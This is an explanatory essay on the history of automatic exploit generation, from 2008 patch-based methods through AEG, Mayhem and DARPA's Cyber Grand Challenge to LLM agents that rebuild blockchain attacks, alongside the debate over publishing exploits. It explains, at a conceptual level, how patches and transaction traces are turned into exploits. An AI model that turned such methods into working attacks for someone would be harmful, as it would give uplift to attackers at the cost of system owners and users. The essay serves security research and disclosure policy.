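# Automatic exploit generation and its disclosure debate as a precedent for measuring what LLM agents add to cyber-offence

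## Vulnerabilities, exploits and disclosure

Automatic exploit generation (AEG) is the production of exploits by a computer program. An exploit is an input or a sequence of actions that uses a flaw in a system to make the system do something it should not allow. Researchers have built such programs for about two decades, and *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2026) reviews 67 studies from 2005 to 2024. In 2008 one group reported deriving exploits from the patches that software makers publish to fix flaws. Security experts have argued since then over what such results prove and whether anyone should publish working exploits. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, have reopened the argument. Programs built on them can now rebuild a working attack from the public record of a single blockchain transaction.

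### From flaw to exploit

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Programming mistakes are the familiar cause, but vulnerabilities can also come from design decisions, careless configuration, or combining two systems that are safe only separately. CERT/CC also distinguishes the product that a vendor repairs, such as Windows 11, from the instances that attackers break into, such as a particular server running Windows 11.

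A trigger is an input that reaches the vulnerability and may, for example, crash the program, but does not yet give an attacker anything useful. Turning a trigger into an exploit can take much more work, and is sometimes impossible because the surrounding code prevents the flaw from being used for harm. In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), the security firm Errata Security objected that that year's patch research had automated only the quickest of several steps: finding which inputs to a function changed by the patch would set off the flaw. In the author's experience, the hardest part was crafting a network packet or file that reaches that function. By the firm's account, turning the flaw into control of the machine was easy about half the time and otherwise often took several days.

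A proof of concept (PoC) is runnable code that demonstrates an exploit in a test setting. Bui and colleagues classify exploits by their payload, the data or code that the exploit delivers. They call an exploit with a harmless payload a PoC and one with a harmful payload "weaponized". Defenders can run a PoC to determine whether a reported flaw is dangerous, and run it again after a repair to see whether the repair works. But a PoC already contains a route to the flaw, which may be the hard part to find, so publishing one can also save an attacker work.

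A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. A vulnerability with no patch is a zero-day. Once a patch exists but some systems still run without it, the vulnerability is a one-day (some writers prefer "n-day"). Actual usage is looser. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three competing definitions of "zero day vulnerability" alone. In one, the public learns of the flaw before the vendor does; in another, the public learns of it before a fix is ready. The same flaw can meet both definitions, so two people may agree that it is a zero-day without noticing that they mean different things.

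One-days matter here because a patch helps reveal the flaw it fixes. Vendors tend to change as little as they can, so anyone who compares the old program with the new one can see where the change was made. Errata Security's post describes the flaw behind Blaster, a computer worm that spread in 2003. The flaw's discoverers refused to publish any details. The post's author was then writing detection rules for a network defence product and needed those details to recognise attacks. He and his colleagues compared the patched and unpatched versions, worked out the flaw and built their own PoC. By 2008 he thought the chances "pretty good" that somebody had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch for any major new vulnerability. This is a practitioner's estimate with no count to support it, but it describes what skilled people were already doing by hand.

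### Who learns of a flaw, and when

Under non-disclosure, whoever knows of a vulnerability keeps it private and hopes that no attacker finds it too. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that data on how well this works are scarce, since the cases are hidden by definition. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with a PoC and sometimes without warning the vendor, so that users can defend themselves and put pressure on the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and the two agree on when to publish. This used to be called "responsible disclosure", a term CERT/CC avoids because vendors and finders each use the word "responsible" to accuse the other side. Under limited disclosure, the finder announces that a flaw exists but withholds the PoC or other technical details, to slow down anyone trying to build an exploit.

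When coordination goes well, the finder reports the vulnerability, and the vendor confirms it and writes a patch. The vendor tells the finder when the patch will come out, and the finder may test the patch. Each drafts a public notice and shows it to the other. On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch, both publish their notices, and the flaw receives an entry in CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities. The people who run the software then have to install the patch. As CERT/CC insists, their systems are not secure until they do.

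Disclosure deadlines keep a slow vendor from delaying publication indefinitely. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. In the example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor patches on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. If no patch is ready by day 90, the team normally publishes then, though it may grant up to 14 extra days to a vendor that is nearly finished. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is 7 days.

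All of this assumes that secrecy holds for a few weeks or months. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the views of the security expert Himanshu Anand, who argues that the 90-day model rests on outdated assumptions, the first being that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person to have spotted it. A case that fits his argument appears in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which in October 2026 described a two-month effort to repair critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif had found one of the two flaws involved with an OpenAI model, and a second company, Wiz, independently discovered and reported both during the same embargo. The coordination held, and the partners had protections ready before disclosure.

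The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy went further, reporting that his own AI agents could find an exploit before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about (post quoted that September in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). This is one person's account of one episode, but if it generalises, even a brief notice of a flaw could help attackers. Project Zero has been trying out brief notices since July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. These notices give less information than Madhavapeddy had, because they identify the product but not the kind of flaw.

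### A record that anyone can replay

A blockchain gives investigators and attackers far better evidence than a patch does. It is a ledger that many computers share and that no single party can easily rewrite. Its entries are transactions, grouped into an ordered series of blocks. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain with its own balance. When a user sends it a transaction, the program runs and moves money according to its rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide for developers, warns that interactions with a contract are irreversible on Ethereum, the platform that most of the research covers.

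Suppose a contract sells vouchers for half a coin each and buys them back at the same price, but mistakenly rounds every refund up to a whole coin. A customer who returns two vouchers together correctly gets one coin, but a customer who returns them one at a time gets two. The rounding rule is the vulnerability. Buying and returning one voucher triggers the flaw and gains the customer half a coin, but if the network charges a fee of 0.6 coins, the customer loses 0.1 coins overall. Now suppose the customer buys twenty vouchers for ten coins and returns them one at a time, in a single longer transaction with a fee of two coins. The refunds total twenty coins, so the customer gains eight coins at the expense of everyone else whose money the contract holds, and the transaction is an exploit. It consists of permitted actions in an order the contract's author did not foresee, rather than malicious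 code in the usual sense.

That transaction stays on the public record, identified by its hash. Its receipt shows whether it succeeded, but not which data changed or which other contracts took part. Finding that out requires running the transaction again, according to Geth's *EVM Tracing*, the documentation of a widely used Ethereum program. The computer takes the balances and stored data as they stood before the block, repeats any earlier transactions in that block, and then executes the transaction of interest while logging every instruction in a record called a trace. For the voucher contract, the trace would show twenty refunds of a whole coin each, and a reader who knew the price would see the mistake at once.

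Real traces are much harder to read, so using them takes skill even though they are complete and public. *From Transactions to Exploits* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 300 attacks and found an average of over 770,000 executed instructions per trace, spread across 17 contracts. In more than 90% of cases, the attacker had deployed their own contract to carry out the steps. The source code is usually missing too, because about 99% of contracts are on the chain only in compiled form, which people can barely follow.

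Anyone can also restore the conditions of the attack. Ethereum's documentation calls the full set of balances, contract code and stored data the "state", which *Ethereum Archive Node* compares to a snapshot of the network at a given block. An ordinary node (a computer that checks and stores the chain) keeps only recent snapshots, but it can regenerate older ones by re-executing past transactions. An archive node stores them all, which takes between 3 and more than 12 terabytes of disk space, and some services offer free occasional access to this data.

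An analyst can use a snapshot to make a forked chain state, a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block. Testing tools do this routinely, and Foundry's *Fork Testing* recommends fixing the block number so that a test gives the same result each time. On a copy taken just before the attack, the voucher contract still holds its coins, and the analyst can run the twenty refunds repeatedly without taking anyone's real coins. The result may differ on the live chain. Cyfrin's *Forked Networks*, from a course for developers, cautions that other people's transactions can arrive in the middle of one's own and change the outcome. A successful replay also proves only that the exploit worked at that block, and the real contract may be empty by now.

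It may also still be vulnerable, because the usual process of patches and deadlines doesn't suit smart contracts well. The other guide titled *Introduction to smart contracts* states that nobody can change a contract's code after its creation, so a repair may mean moving users and their money to a new contract. CERT/CC asks whom a finder should coordinate with when a system is decentralised and has no single vendor, but leaves the question open. Meanwhile, the attack has already made the evidence public, regardless of what any finder or vendor might have preferred.

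### Agents, oracles and the attacker's gain

An LLM by itself produces text, including program code. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as an LLM that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, such as compiling a program or looking up a transaction. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The loop ends when a stopping condition is met.

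For exploit generation, that condition is often an oracle, an automatic check of whether the generated exploit achieved the stated effect. A person attacking a system by hand can see whether the attack worked. A program that generates exploits needs a built-in check, as Bui and colleagues point out, or nobody can tell which of its outputs are correct. For the voucher contract, a suitable oracle would run the candidate exploit on the forked chain state and test whether the customer's account ends with more coins than it began with, after fees. If not, the agent receives the failure and tries again. But an oracle checks only what its author put into it, so this one would pass both a program that exploits the rounding rule and one that replays the original attacker's steps without isolating the mistake.

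In *TxRay*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind that starts from a seed transaction, the recorded transaction it uses as its first piece of evidence. Patches can also be the starting point. In *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, Laurente-Ticong (November 2026) reported that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits.

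When a machine produces a working exploit from public evidence, what an attacker gains depends on what the same person could have done without the machine. Researchers call the difference from that baseline uplift. In the voucher case, a working exploit could be a poor measure of danger. The coins are gone, a competent analyst could have reconstructed the attack from the trace, and somebody may have published a PoC already. One public registry that *TxBench* (2026) draws on covers 932 incidents, each with a PoC that reproduces the attack on a copy of the chain. However, Su and colleagues found no PoC for about half of the attacks they surveyed. Another contract with the same rounding mistake may still hold money, and a person who could never have read the trace might now have working code.

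## Generating exploits from patches and programs

Skilled people were already turning patches into exploits by hand when a university group automated part of the work. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues took five security patches for Microsoft software and derived from each an input that triggered the flaw it fixed. They called the task automatic patch-based exploit generation (APEG). Their fastest case took less than 30 seconds. Practitioners mostly accepted the technique but disputed the name, because many of them would not have called the results exploits.

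### Working backwards from a patch

An APEG system receives two versions of the same software, the vulnerable version P and the patched version P′, with no description of the flaw. It also needs a safety policy, written φ, which is a rule that classifies the state of the running program as safe or unsafe at every step. For instance, φ might return "unsafe" whenever user input overwrites a return address, the record a program keeps of where to resume when a function finishes. If P(x) means running P on the input x, the task is to find an x for which

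φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

An exploit generated from a patch is an input that breaks a safety rule, φ, in the unpatched program but does no harm in the patched one. Brumley and colleagues define an exploit as any input for which φ returns "unsafe", so the choice of φ determines what counts as success.

They explain the method with a toy program that reads a whole number and sets aside memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so it can count to 4,294,967,295 (2³² − 1) and then starts again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. If the input is even, the program adds 2, and if the input is odd, it adds 3. It then resizes a block of memory to that many bytes. For almost every input the sum is slightly larger than the input, as it should be. For the three largest inputs the sum wraps round:

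| Input | Added | Size of the memory block |
|---|---|---|
| 4,294,967,293 (odd) | 3 | 0 bytes |
| 4,294,967,294 (even) | 2 | 0 bytes |
| 4,294,967,295 (odd) | 3 | 2 bytes |

Later code uses a block that is far too small, which at best crashes the program and at worst lets an attacker take control of it. Only 3 of the 2³² possible inputs cause this, so random guessing would take more than a billion attempts on average.

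The patch adds one line, which checks that the sum is larger than the input and stops with an error if it isn't. Every input that exploits the old version fails this check, so instead of guessing, the system only has to locate the check and find an input that fails it.

Locating it requires comparing the two versions. Microsoft's programs come in compiled form, so the group used EBDS, a free tool from the security firm eEye that lists changed instructions. Because EBDS compares mainly the form of the instructions, it also reports changes that make no difference, such as replacing "i > 10" with "i − 1 > 9". The system may waste time on these changes, but it discards them at the end, after finding that the two versions behave alike.

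For each new check, the system works backwards through the program and collects the conditions that an input must satisfy to arrive at the check and fail it. On the toy program's even branch, with s standing for the sum, the conditions are:

input mod 2 = 0, and s = (input + 2) mod 2³², and not (s > input).

This is a weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the input that still guarantees the outcome. A program called a solver then searches for values that satisfy this logical condition. Here the only one is 4,294,967,294. The odd branch yields the other two exploits, and the system can generate variants by requiring the next answer to differ from the last.

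The answer is only a candidate, since a new check may not correspond to a real vulnerability. The final step is to run the old program on the candidate under a monitor that applies φ.

Real programs are harder because many routes can lead to the same check, and the formula must include a route on which the check can fail. Dynamic analysis runs the program on an ordinary input and builds a formula for the single route that input takes. The formula is small, but earlier steps on that route may make failure impossible. Static analysis reads the code without running it and covers all the routes at once, but the resulting formula can be too large to solve. The group's contribution was to combine the two in a system that follows a recorded run part of the way and then considers every route from that point to the check.

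Whether the solver finishes can depend on how far the analysis follows the recording. In one of the Microsoft cases, a flaw in handling the IGMP network protocol, the vulnerable function was at the end of a chain of five function calls. When static analysis covered the last two functions, the formula included 496 routes and the solver finished in 23 seconds. Adding a third function raised the count to 10,416 routes, and the solver ran out of memory.

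### Five Microsoft patches

The table gives the times in seconds that Brumley and colleagues measured. The last column is the time to compare the two versions plus the time of the fastest analysis that worked.

| Flaw | Comparison | Dynamic | Static | Combined | Fastest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA_SetItem (reachable through Internet Explorer) | 371.9 | 5.7 | 83.5 | 11.5 | 378 |
| ASPNet_Filter (web server) | 16.6 | 11.6 | failed | not reported | 28 |
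| IGMP (networking) | 157.1 | failed | failed | 29.1 | 186 |
| GDI (graphics) | 109.0 | 10.3 | 26.4 | 13.6 | 119 |
| PNG (image files) | 27.1 | failed | failed | 104.3 | 131 |

In four of the five cases, the off-the-shelf comparison took longer than all the steps the group had built itself. Combining the dynamic and static analyses worked for IGMP and PNG, where no input following the recorded path could fail the check and the static formula exhausted the solver's memory. Static analysis failed on ASPNet_Filter because the system did not model some of the operating-system functions involved.

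The flaws differed in what an attacker could do with them. DSA_SetItem was the real flaw behind the toy example, and malicious websites were already exploiting it widely. GDI was another integer overflow, while PNG was a buffer overflow, in which data spills past the end of the space reserved for it. All three corrupt memory. ASPNet_Filter let an outsider read protected folders on a web server, where scripts often contained passwords. The IGMP flaw let an attacker freeze the whole machine with a malformed packet.

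The group knew of no public exploit for ASPNet_Filter, IGMP or PNG. For DSA_SetItem, the system produced the public exploit and two new variants. The group checked the ASPNet_Filter and IGMP results by hand instead of with the oracle, because it had not written a φ to detect a leaked file or an endless loop.

The times also exclude some of the work. Dynamic analysis needs an ordinary input that already comes close to the flaw, and the group supplied these inputs: a web page that called the vulnerable function, a request from a server's log, and an image saved from PowerPoint. The times also cover only the check that turned out to be exploitable, because the group assumed an attacker would try all the checks in parallel on hijacked computers. This second omission matters little for most of the five cases, because an attacker who started with the least-changed functions would have reached the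 right check on the first try in four cases and on the third in the other.

Five successes cannot show how often the method would work, and Brumley and colleagues did not claim that it always would. For example, they excluded patches that fix an overflow by enlarging the memory block instead of adding a check. They argued that because defenders should estimate attackers' abilities conservatively, anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit", and they proposed changes to how vendors distribute patches.

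### The dispute over the word "exploit"

Errata Security listed five steps in turning a patch into an exploit and objected that the paper had automated only the quickest. That step, working out which inputs would trigger the flaw, seldom took a skilled person more than a couple of minutes. Before it, the firm's staff had to find the differences between the two versions. Afterwards, they had to build a packet or file that reached the changed function, turn the flaw into control of the machine, and adapt the exploit to different versions of the target.

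The objection slightly understates what the paper achieved. When the system started from a complete web request or image file, it produced something an attacker could send to reach the vulnerable function from outside. But somebody had to supply that starting input, and Errata Security considered reaching the function the hardest part of the job. For software libraries, which other programs call on, the paper counts a set of arguments to a function as an exploit, even without a route to that function from outside. Libraries accounted for most of Microsoft's security-related updates in 2006, 84% by the group's own survey.

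In *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008), the security researcher Halvar Flake praised the work with the solver but called the outputs vulnerability triggers rather than exploits. He argued that crashing a program doesn't compromise it, and that turning an overflow into a useful attack is often long and painful. He also thought the five flaws were extremely simple. A patch may reveal that some value must stay below a limit, but if the program computes that value from a series of earlier events, the system has no way to set it. Flake's example was a different IGMP flaw, an overflow that an attacker could exploit only after altering the program's state in a complicated way.

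Ollmann (2008), in a post also titled *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, doubted that attackers would bother. Skilled reverse engineers would need a lot of effort to build and maintain a reliable generator, and they could already write exploits fast enough to keep their employers happy. He had seen underground prices rise for exploits available within hours of a patch and collapse a day or two later, which showed that speed had value, but he thought people were fast enough. This argument about the baseline is strongest for attackers who already employed such engineers and weaker for those who could not hire them. Clausing (2008), in *More on automated exploit generation*, written for the SANS Institute's security diary, called the result significant and the hype "over the top", and referred readers to Flake.

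Flake was right that the DSA_SetItem, GDI and PNG results began as crashes, but he was wrong about the other two. Without any further work, an attacker could use the ASPNet_Filter input to read files that the server was supposed to protect, and the IGMP packet to freeze the machine.

Even the exploits for the memory flaws did more than crash the program. The group could choose which location to overwrite, but could not predict where Windows would place the program's data, because the layout changed each time the program started. So they repeated the attack until the layout matched. They report gaining control in all three cases, but not how many attempts this took. A reader commenting under Flake's post made a similar point about the chosen addresses, calling the result a partial exploit, "a bit further along than just a crash", that still needed a lot of know-how and manual work.

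Brumley later made much the same distinction as his critics. A slide in *Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation* (Brumley, 2011) states that the earlier system automatically generated only inputs that violated new checks, "Not control flow hijacks". The earlier work did produce such hijacks, which make a program run instructions of the attacker's choosing, but with human help.

The broad definition of "exploit" was still reasonable, because nobody knows in advance what an unexplained patch fixes, and it would make no sense to require a hijack from a flaw that can only leak files. But the paper uses the same word when it warns that whoever receives a patch first could compromise most of the remaining vulnerable computers. That would require an exploit that works quickly on a great many machines, which the experiments did not test for.

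### Writing the attacker's goal into the formula

In his 2009 master's thesis at Oxford, Sean Heelan had the narrower goal of generating exploits that run an attacker's code. In a passage reposted by rajeshdon79 (2010), he complains that the patch-based work largely ignored this possibility.

Heelan (2009), in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, describes a system that tracks how input data moves through a program and then uses a solver to build the exploit. The system starts with an input that crashes the program. It combines a formula for the path to the crash with a condition that describes a successful attack, and the solver then looks for an input that satisfies both. The method handled three kinds of memory corruption, and Heelan tested it on benchmarks that included a flaw in a large, real-world server application. He didn't expect to release the code because he was "fairly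 sure" that he had signed his rights over to the university.

Heelan also explained why better software testing would not be enough to solve the problem. A testing tool can work out its next input from the path that the previous one took through the program. But a heap exploit usually requires the attacker to first arrange the heap, the pool of memory that a program allocates and frees as it runs, and the path that leads to the crash contains no information about how to do that. In a later post about his doctoral thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, he judged that his 2009 approach worked in some settings with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices, but was not a reasonable way to generate exploits for real-world software. He returned to the subject in 2026 with an experiment on LLM agents.

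The next system came from Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon University and needed neither a patch nor a crash. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, gave it the source code of a program and asked it both to find a flaw and to exploit it. They defined an exploit as an input x that satisfies two conditions together:

Π_bug(x) ∧ Π_exploit(x) = true.

The symbol ∧ means "and". Π_bug holds when the input makes the program break a safety rule, roughly the condition the 2008 paper required. Π_exploit holds when the input also achieves the attacker's goal. In the experiments, that goal was a shell, a command prompt from which the attacker can run any command with the program's privileges.

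The worked example is iwconfig, a Linux utility for configuring wireless networks, which copied its first argument into a 32-byte space without checking the length. AEG uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with a placeholder instead of a real input and records the condition that the placeholder must meet at each branch. When AEG reaches the unsafe copy, it finds that any argument longer than 32 bytes will overflow the space, which satisfies Π_bug.

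The system then runs the compiled program on one such argument to see how memory is laid out, which can't be determined from the source code. It uses those details to write Π_exploit, which requires the attacker's code to be in memory and the return address to lead to it. The solver finds an argument that meets all the conditions, and the system runs the program again to check that a shell opens. The whole process took under two seconds. The two conditions express Flake's distinction in logical form, since many arguments satisfy the first but only a tiny fraction of those satisfy both.

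Symbolic execution became the field's standard tool, and 28 of the 67 studies that Bui and colleagues reviewed used it. Its weakness is that each branch can double the number of paths through the program. Even a simple loop that copies a 42-byte input produces 42 cases, one for each possible length of the text. Avgerinos and colleagues reduced the number of cases by imposing conditions before the search began. If the system considers only inputs of the maximum length, which are the most likely to overflow something, one case remains. They also gave priority to paths on which the system had already found a harmless mistake, reasoning that a programmer who had miscounted once had probably done so again nearby.

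The system produced 16 exploits for 14 programs, taking just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits used previously unknown flaws. For ten exploits, the system needed only the source code. For five, the user had to specify part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address, and for one the user had to supply almost a complete web request. The group picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results don't give a success rate for software in general.

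They also left aside two common defences. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves a program's contents to unpredictable memory addresses, and data execution prevention (DEP) stops the computer from running code stored in memory that the program can write to. Either defence would usually have meant more work for an attacker.

The paper nevertheless claimed that practical AEG "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". It also said there was no basis for believing that untrained attackers would find it hard to discover flaws and build exploits for them. Before the paper was presented, a practitioner who signed as dave attacked these claims on the Dailydave mailing list. He said that the system automated trivial problems and that the introduction was "pure media trolling". He wrongly named iwconfig as one of the two new discoveries, which were in expect and htget.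 But his main complaint holds up, because the study did not give the system to any untrained attackers or compare it with what they could do without it.

He also scorned a sentence that called heap overflows a "straight-forward extension". The group later changed its mind, and its 2014 overview, *Automatic Exploit Generation*, lists heap overflows on modern operating systems among the difficult challenges remaining.

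The group's next system, Mayhem, worked on compiled programs without needing their source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) reports shell-opening exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows. Two of the flaws exploited were previously unknown. Generating an exploit took between 2 seconds and nearly 4 hours. Mayhem saved unfinished paths through a program to disk when memory ran short, and it could handle cases where the input determines which memory address the program reads. Without that second ability, it would have missed about 40% of the exploits.

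For ten of the 29 programs, including six of the seven on Windows, Mayhem started from an input that already crashed the program. It turned these known triggers into exploits, but found the flaws in the other programs itself. The crashing inputs were sometimes essential. When the group shortened them for six programs, removing a single character was sometimes enough to stop Mayhem from producing an exploit within the time limit.

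### A contest between machines

In these papers the researchers chose the programs, tuned the system and decided what to report. The *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a public contest run by the American military's research agency, DARPA, took most of those choices away. It started with over 100 teams, each of which built a system that had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove that the flaws existed and repair them without human help. Trail of Bits, one of the competitors, wrote in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that every team in the qualifying round received the same 131 programs. Seven teams competed for nearly $4 million in prizes at the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

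The contest required a "proof of vulnerability", an input that compromised the program when the organisers ran it. Each system now defended its own copies of the programs while attacking its rivals' copies, so an exploit that worked on the original might fail against a version that a rival had repaired. But the organisers had simplified the environment. Programs could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, whereas AEG had needed to model about 70 to analyse ordinary Linux software.

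DARPA (2016) confirmed that a version of Mayhem, entered by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, had won. Mayhem became the first machine invited to the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, where it played against human teams and was ahead of some of them at times, but finished last.

As fuzyll (2016) points out in *the only winning move*, Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. It still won, so the ranking reflected more than skill at generating exploits, and the victory is weaker evidence of that skill than it might seem. The contest did show that the whole cycle of finding, proving and repairing flaws could run without people.

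Nine years after the final, *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) still found no general, easy-to-use technique for generating exploits automatically. The existing techniques worked only for particular kinds of program or flaw, and using them took considerable expertise in program analysis.

### From trigger to intrusion

Much of the argument since 2008 has been about where a given result falls on the four-stage scale below. Each stage requires different evidence.

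| Stage | What the attacker has | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An input that reaches the flaw | A crash or a broken safety rule |
| Working exploit | An input that achieves a stated effect in a test setting | An oracle, such as a check that a shell opens |
| Reliable exploit | An exploit that usually works on the systems attackers meet, with their defences on | Success rates across versions and settings |
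| Completed intrusion | Access to a real target, or damage to it | The outcome on that target |

The Carnegie Mellon overview gives the best figures on the gap between triggering a bug and exploiting it. In June 2012 the group ran the 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, a version of Linux, on crude test inputs. After 13 minutes they had 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs. They checked these by hand and found that an attacker could use only five to take control of a program. Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five, each in under half a minute. It missed the fifth because of one superfluous condition in the formula. After the group removed that condition, Mayhem produced the exploit in less than five seconds.

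Counting crashes would therefore have exaggerated the danger about 150-fold, and counting distinct bugs would have exaggerated it about tenfold. In a larger project on the same directory, the group found more than 13,000 bugs and knew more than 150 of them to be exploitable. The Debian figures also show that automating this stage is useful, because a developer could use Mayhem to learn within seconds that a bug was dangerous. Mayhem's failure to build an exploit, however, did not prove that a bug was safe.

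Reliability is a separate problem, because small changes can break an exploit. Avgerinos and colleagues note that starting a program from a different directory changes its memory layout, and that most proof-of-concept exploits in public advisories don't work without modification. AEG could compensate for such differences. Mayhem did not try to bypass ASLR or DEP, and Cha and colleagues expected those defences to stop many of its exploits.

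But another system from the same university, called Q, could rebuild an exploit that the two defences had stopped so that it evaded both, provided that the program kept at least 20 kilobytes of its code at fixed addresses, as many did at the time. According to the survey *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?* (2018), most attackers had responded to the spread of defences against hijacking by turning to exploits that corrupt a program's data and leave its sequence of instructions alone. A test that counted only hijacks would have missed these exploits.

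Even a reliable exploit may be of little use to an intruder. The overview's main example is a flaw in acpi_listen, a minor Debian utility. Mayhem exploited it in half a second, and the group published the details because the program is not on the attack surface, the part of a system an attacker can reach. Fourteen of AEG's 16 exploits were local and did not work over a network. Some could still matter in an intrusion already under way. The iwconfig exploit, for example, would give somebody with an ordinary account full control of the computer.

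In a 2014 overview, the Carnegie Mellon group itself wrote that AEG was not yet "automatically churning out weapons-grade exploits for an arbitrary program". Most published systems dealt with fairly simple bugs in small programs, while attackers needed exploits for complicated bugs in large programs such as Internet Explorer.

The distance between the stages also depends on the flaw. It was short for ASPNet_Filter because the input that triggered the flaw also read the protected files. On a live server with passwords in those folders, the 28-second result would have taken an attacker most of the way to an intrusion.

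## Should working exploits be released?

Security experts were arguing about whether to publish exploits years before programs could write them. Somebody who has a working exploit can give it to the vendor alone, share it with companies that build defences, or publish it. The inventor of an exploit generator also has to decide whether to release the generator, since anyone with a copy could make exploits that no researcher has examined. Much of the case for publishing an exploit only requires that somebody have it, so sharing it privately would often be enough.

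### Worms built from published code

In October 2001 Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, accused researchers of arming people who write computer worms. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) listed five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda. For each one, someone had already published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaw it used. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code.

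The copied code is good evidence that worm authors used what researchers had published, but it doesn't show how many worms there would have been without publication. Culp started from the worms and looked back for published exploits, without counting those that never became worms. He conceded that some worm authors are "quite smart" and that worms would still be possible in the best of conditions, but he complained that publication let "even relative novices" build destructive programs.

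Culp rejected the usual reasons for publishing exploits. Administrators need a patch or a workaround, he wrote, and don't need to understand the flaw to apply it, just as people don't need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. He argued that published exploits had failed to spur users into protecting themselves, since few had installed patches that vendors released as much as a year before some of the worms struck. He also warned that if openness inevitably led to attacks, vendors would look for other ways to protect their customers. He wanted researchers to publish which products a flaw affects, what damage it allows and what users should do about it, but not how to exploit it.

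The strongest part of this argument concerns unpatched machines, because an exploit published on the day of a patch can work against them for months. But the exploit would have to stay secret for just as long to protect them, and Errata Security thought that somebody would often have a working exploit within a day of a major patch. Withholding the exploit mainly keeps it from people who can't write one themselves. Much of the dispute is about how many such people there are and how much harm they do.

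### What defenders do with an exploit

Culp's aspirin comparison works for an administrator who has a patch to install, but not for people who write detection rules. In the Blaster case, the finders withheld the details, much as Culp would have wished, and the defender who wrote Errata Security's post could not protect his customers until he had reverse-engineered the patch. His rules recognised any attempt to use the vulnerability, not just one particular exploit, so he needed to understand the flaw as well as have a sample attack.

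Avgerinos and colleagues suggested feeding generated exploits to programs that write detection rules, so that defenders would not have to wait for a real attack. Their system could also produce many variants of one exploit, including 3,265 for iwconfig within an hour. Defenders could test a rule against these variants and find any it missed before an attacker did.

Detection rules matter most while there is no patch, when they may be the best protection available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research on flaws that attackers were already using, which stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after somebody detected the attack. The Blaster case doesn't quite establish that the exploit had to be public, because a private report to the companies that write detection rules would have served the same customers. But somebody would have had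 to choose those companies, and any firm left out would have been no better off than the post's author was.

A working exploit also helps developers decide which bugs to fix first. This is the main argument of *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the Carnegie Mellon group's 2014 overview. Ubuntu's public database alone listed more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013, and an exploit proves that a given bug is dangerous. Since developers set these priorities, the argument is a reason to build exploits and send them to developers. It supports publication only if the developers won't act.

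The security writer Bruce Schneier thought vendors generally would not fix flaws unless forced to. In November 2001 he answered Culp, accusing Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict information about vulnerabilities. In a 2007 essay that called full disclosure "a damned good idea", he argued that vulnerabilities hurt users much more than they hurt the company that wrote the software, so the company treats them as a public-relations problem and fixes them when the publicity gets bad enough. By his account, vendors at first ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, then called the flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details, and started fixing them only after researchers published everything. Private reporting had since become normal, but Schneier believed it worked only because researchers could still threaten to publish.

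This history is from memory and includes no counts. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software, and mentioned anecdotes of vendors who didn't respond to it. Even if Schneier is right that the threat of publication pushes vendors to release patches, publishing an exploit after the patch is out can't make the vendor release it any sooner. The pressure argument therefore supports publishing when a vendor stalls, but has little bearing on the much more common case of a flaw with a patch that many people haven't installed.

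Not everyone accepted that the publishers were acting for users. CSO magazine paired Schneier's essay with an opposing one by Marcus Ranum. According to the magazine's notice on a security mailing list, smcalearney (2007), *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, Ranum called disclosure a marketing ploy that had fostered a "grey-market economy in exploits". Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, objected most to researchers who publish before telling the vendor. He argued that most users lack both the time and the skill to protect themselves, so they must wait for the vendor's fix while attackers already have the details.

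### Would attackers have found it anyway?

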